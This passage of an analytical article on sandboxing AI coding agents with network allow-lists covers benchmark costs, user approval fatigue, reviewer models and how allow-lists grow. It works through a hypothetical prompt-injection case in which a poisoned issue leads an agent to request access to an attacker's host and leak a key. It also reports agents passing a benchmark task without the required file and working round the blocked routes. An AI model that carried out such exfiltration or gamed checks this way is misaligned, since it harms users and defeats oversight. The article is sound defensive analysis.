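Seven tasks could not be solved without violating the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the file system. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, whose hosts were not on the allow-list. Thirteen runs passed that task anyway, because the agent submitted the right number without the file and the benchmark checked only the number.

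On the other 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early, but more runs ran out of time (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or ended with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). Some wrong solutions were nearly right. On a statistics task, for example, most agents computed the correct answer but failed the check because they installed the software where no other program could find it.

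Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each with GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate barely changed on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Agents spent the extra money mostly on workarounds. In 97% of cases, the agent had abandoned the blocked route and rebuilt its tools from source or found substitute data.

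About 60% of Grok 4.5's extra spending went on the seven impossible tasks, based on subtracting the cost of the 82 solvable tasks from the total. An owner could avoid much of this spending by telling the agent what the policy forbids, or by setting a budget for each task.

An owner can also predict which tasks a policy will make harder. The researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. The agents' success rate hardly changed on tasks where those solutions still worked, but fell by 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a different one. A company could similarly run its usual builds under a new policy before applying it to agents.

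### How much of the cost comes from the network list

The strictest policy tightened network, file and privilege limits together, so the experiment cannot isolate the allow-list's effect. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success on all 89 tasks was 73.7% in the control condition, 61.4% under the middle policy, which removed administrator rights, and 59.4% under the strictest policy. Most of the loss therefore occurred without network restrictions. The allow-list's effect could be larger than the remaining two percentage points, since the added restrictions may have interacted, but an agent that already runs without administrator rights would probably see a smaller drop than the one in the headline figures.

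Agents ran into the network limit more often than the other limits. Of 2,051 runs with complete records, 500 included a refused connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. Some of these were automatic retries by package installers. Although the benchmark's solutions used 21 domains that were missing from the list, only the Hugging Face task became impossible for that reason alone. The other tasks could use an equivalent from an approved host. For example, agents that could not download a statistics package from the R language's main archive eventually found it in an approved Ubuntu repository.

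However, the list of 205 domains is long, and it includes GitHub and a wildcard for Amazon's cloud, where any customer can store data. With the invented 2% chance per host from the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of the 205 serves the attacker is about 98%. A list short enough to prevent leaks through approved hosts might hinder the agent far more, but Boundary-Bench did not test one. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much their policies hinder the agent, but not how much security those policies provide.

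### What a sandbox saves

A sandbox also saves the user time by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic reported an 84% fall in prompts in its internal use, but gave no sample size, period or method. The starting point was also high, since without a sandbox Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs most commands.

OpenAI has a similar figure for Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, the agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have needed a user's approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

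With fewer prompts, users should be able to give each one more attention. But many of the remaining prompts are requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so a careless approval can do more harm.

### How a list grows

Anthropic explains that when a command in Claude Code's sandbox needs a new host, the user's approval adds that host to the allow-list for future use.

Suppose the attacker claims in the poisoned issue that the project's tests need a data file from collector.example. The agent tries to fetch the file, and Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the connection. She has approved twenty similar requests that day and wants to finish the repair. If she approves this one, collector.example becomes an approved destination, so the proxy will let the key through.

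Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to look harder at some decisions than at others.

The same article reports more direct evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is far too low to protect an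 allow-list.

The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A request to contact a host has the same weakness, since the user can learn little from the host's name about who can read what the agent sends there.

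People also approve requests in bulk. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any program written in Python or JavaScript. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let every command beginning with "python" run outside the Codex sandbox. Such a rule lets the agent reach any host, even if nobody has added that host to the network list.

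*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as consent to future requests, because users may have approved out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learned from this user's twenty approvals would start approving collector.example itself.

### Approval by the user

The obvious way to keep the list from growing is to make approvals expire. NVIDIA advises that they should "never be cached or persisted", because an attacker can later exploit a permission that the user granted for a good reason. If she once lets the agent change her shell's start-up file, an injected instruction could later use the same permission to plant code there. Under NVIDIA's rule, a mistaken approval of collector.example would permit only one connection. The attacker could still receive a key through it, but could not use the same approval the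 next day to take the source code.

Asking every time also produces more prompts, and NVIDIA acknowledges that users get into the habit of approving them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the system less safe. The study had no human subjects, but its result agrees with the decline in Anthropic's experiment. NVIDIA recommends putting routine destinations on a narrow allow-list and keeping manual approval for rare cases. The advice against lasting approvals therefore works only if somebody has already written a good list.

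Users may not be the right people to write the list. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a reviewing model, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

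The third group's block rate for excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's and 14.5 points lower than the second's. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when asked.

Yan's results are more favorable to human reviewers than Anthropic's. People who approved each action did about 6 points better than the reviewing model. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave them reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one bad request among hundreds is in a position more like that of Anthropic's testers.

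### Approval by an administrator

An administrator can decide on new hosts away from the task, with time to check who runs them. By default, though, Claude Code merges the administrator's list with those in the user's and the project's settings, so a developer can add hosts that the administrator left out. A separate setting makes Claude Code accept only the administrator's domains and block any other host without asking the user, so nobody can add collector.example by approving a prompt. A developer can still exclude a command from the sandbox, and that command would bypass the list.

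OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This causes less delay than a fixed list, but an attacker is most likely to use an unfamiliar host.

The drawback of a fixed list is the delay when an agent needs something that isn't on it. If the administrator takes days to answer, developers may move the work to a tool without restrictions.

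### Approval by a reviewing model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews the agent's approval requests in place of the user. In the OpenAI sample, this reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Overall, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer.

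Text that misleads the agent must not also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. The reviewer therefore does not see the text of a poisoned issue that the agent reads. The issue can still influence the tool calls the reviewer sees, because a hijacked agent writes them.

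In the tests described there, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A later version refused 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the reviewer. But the success rate was only 0.09% when its latest models ran without the reviewer, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Trębacz and colleagues are more cautious about OpenAI's version, which their testers managed to mislead. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

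Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer that is hard to inspect or control. None of the 21 academic proposals they surveyed combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code.

### Keeping the agent out of the decision

The earlier calculation treated the allow-list as fixed. If somebody can extend it during a session, an injected instruction can succeed without finding any gap in the enforcement. Let a again be the chance that the agent follows the instruction, and let g be the chance that the approver grants the resulting request for a new host. This route then adds a risk of

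a · g

The table uses a = 0.05 and takes g from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who can add a host during the session | g | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewing model | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| User, early in the session | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| User, after 50 or more prompts | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Without any allow-list, the risk was 0.05. A list that a tired user can extend is barely an improvement. These numbers are only a guide, because the experiment used dangerous commands rather than requests for new hosts. An attacker who can tailor the request to the approver would probably succeed more often.

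The guarantee holds only if neither the agent nor any text it has read can add an entry to the list. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* requires that the agent "never grants itself access" and describes a common flaw in agent systems, where the agent or untrusted data it reads can influence decisions about what the agent may do. The settings file must be protected from the agent, but that isn't enough if the agent can trigger an approval prompt, because the user may then approve a host that an attacker chose, as in the collector.example case.

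Removing entries is safe for this purpose, so the list may shrink during a session but must not grow. Progent's solver applies the same test to its policies. NVIDIA likewise says that warning signs, such as unusual behaviour by the agent, may reduce the agent's authority but must never increase it. A reviewing model that can only refuse requests can therefore help without weakening the guarantee. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether the repository receiving a code change is public, private or trusted. This could stop a leak to the attacker's repository on code.example, even though the host is approved.

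Agents cannot reach a new host until a person, working outside the session, adds it to an allow-list that the agents cannot edit. The proxy's log of refusals shows which other hosts agents have tried to reach. Whoever reviews the log should check who controls each host and what the host does with data it receives. They should give little weight to the agent's stated reason for wanting access, because an attacker may have supplied it.
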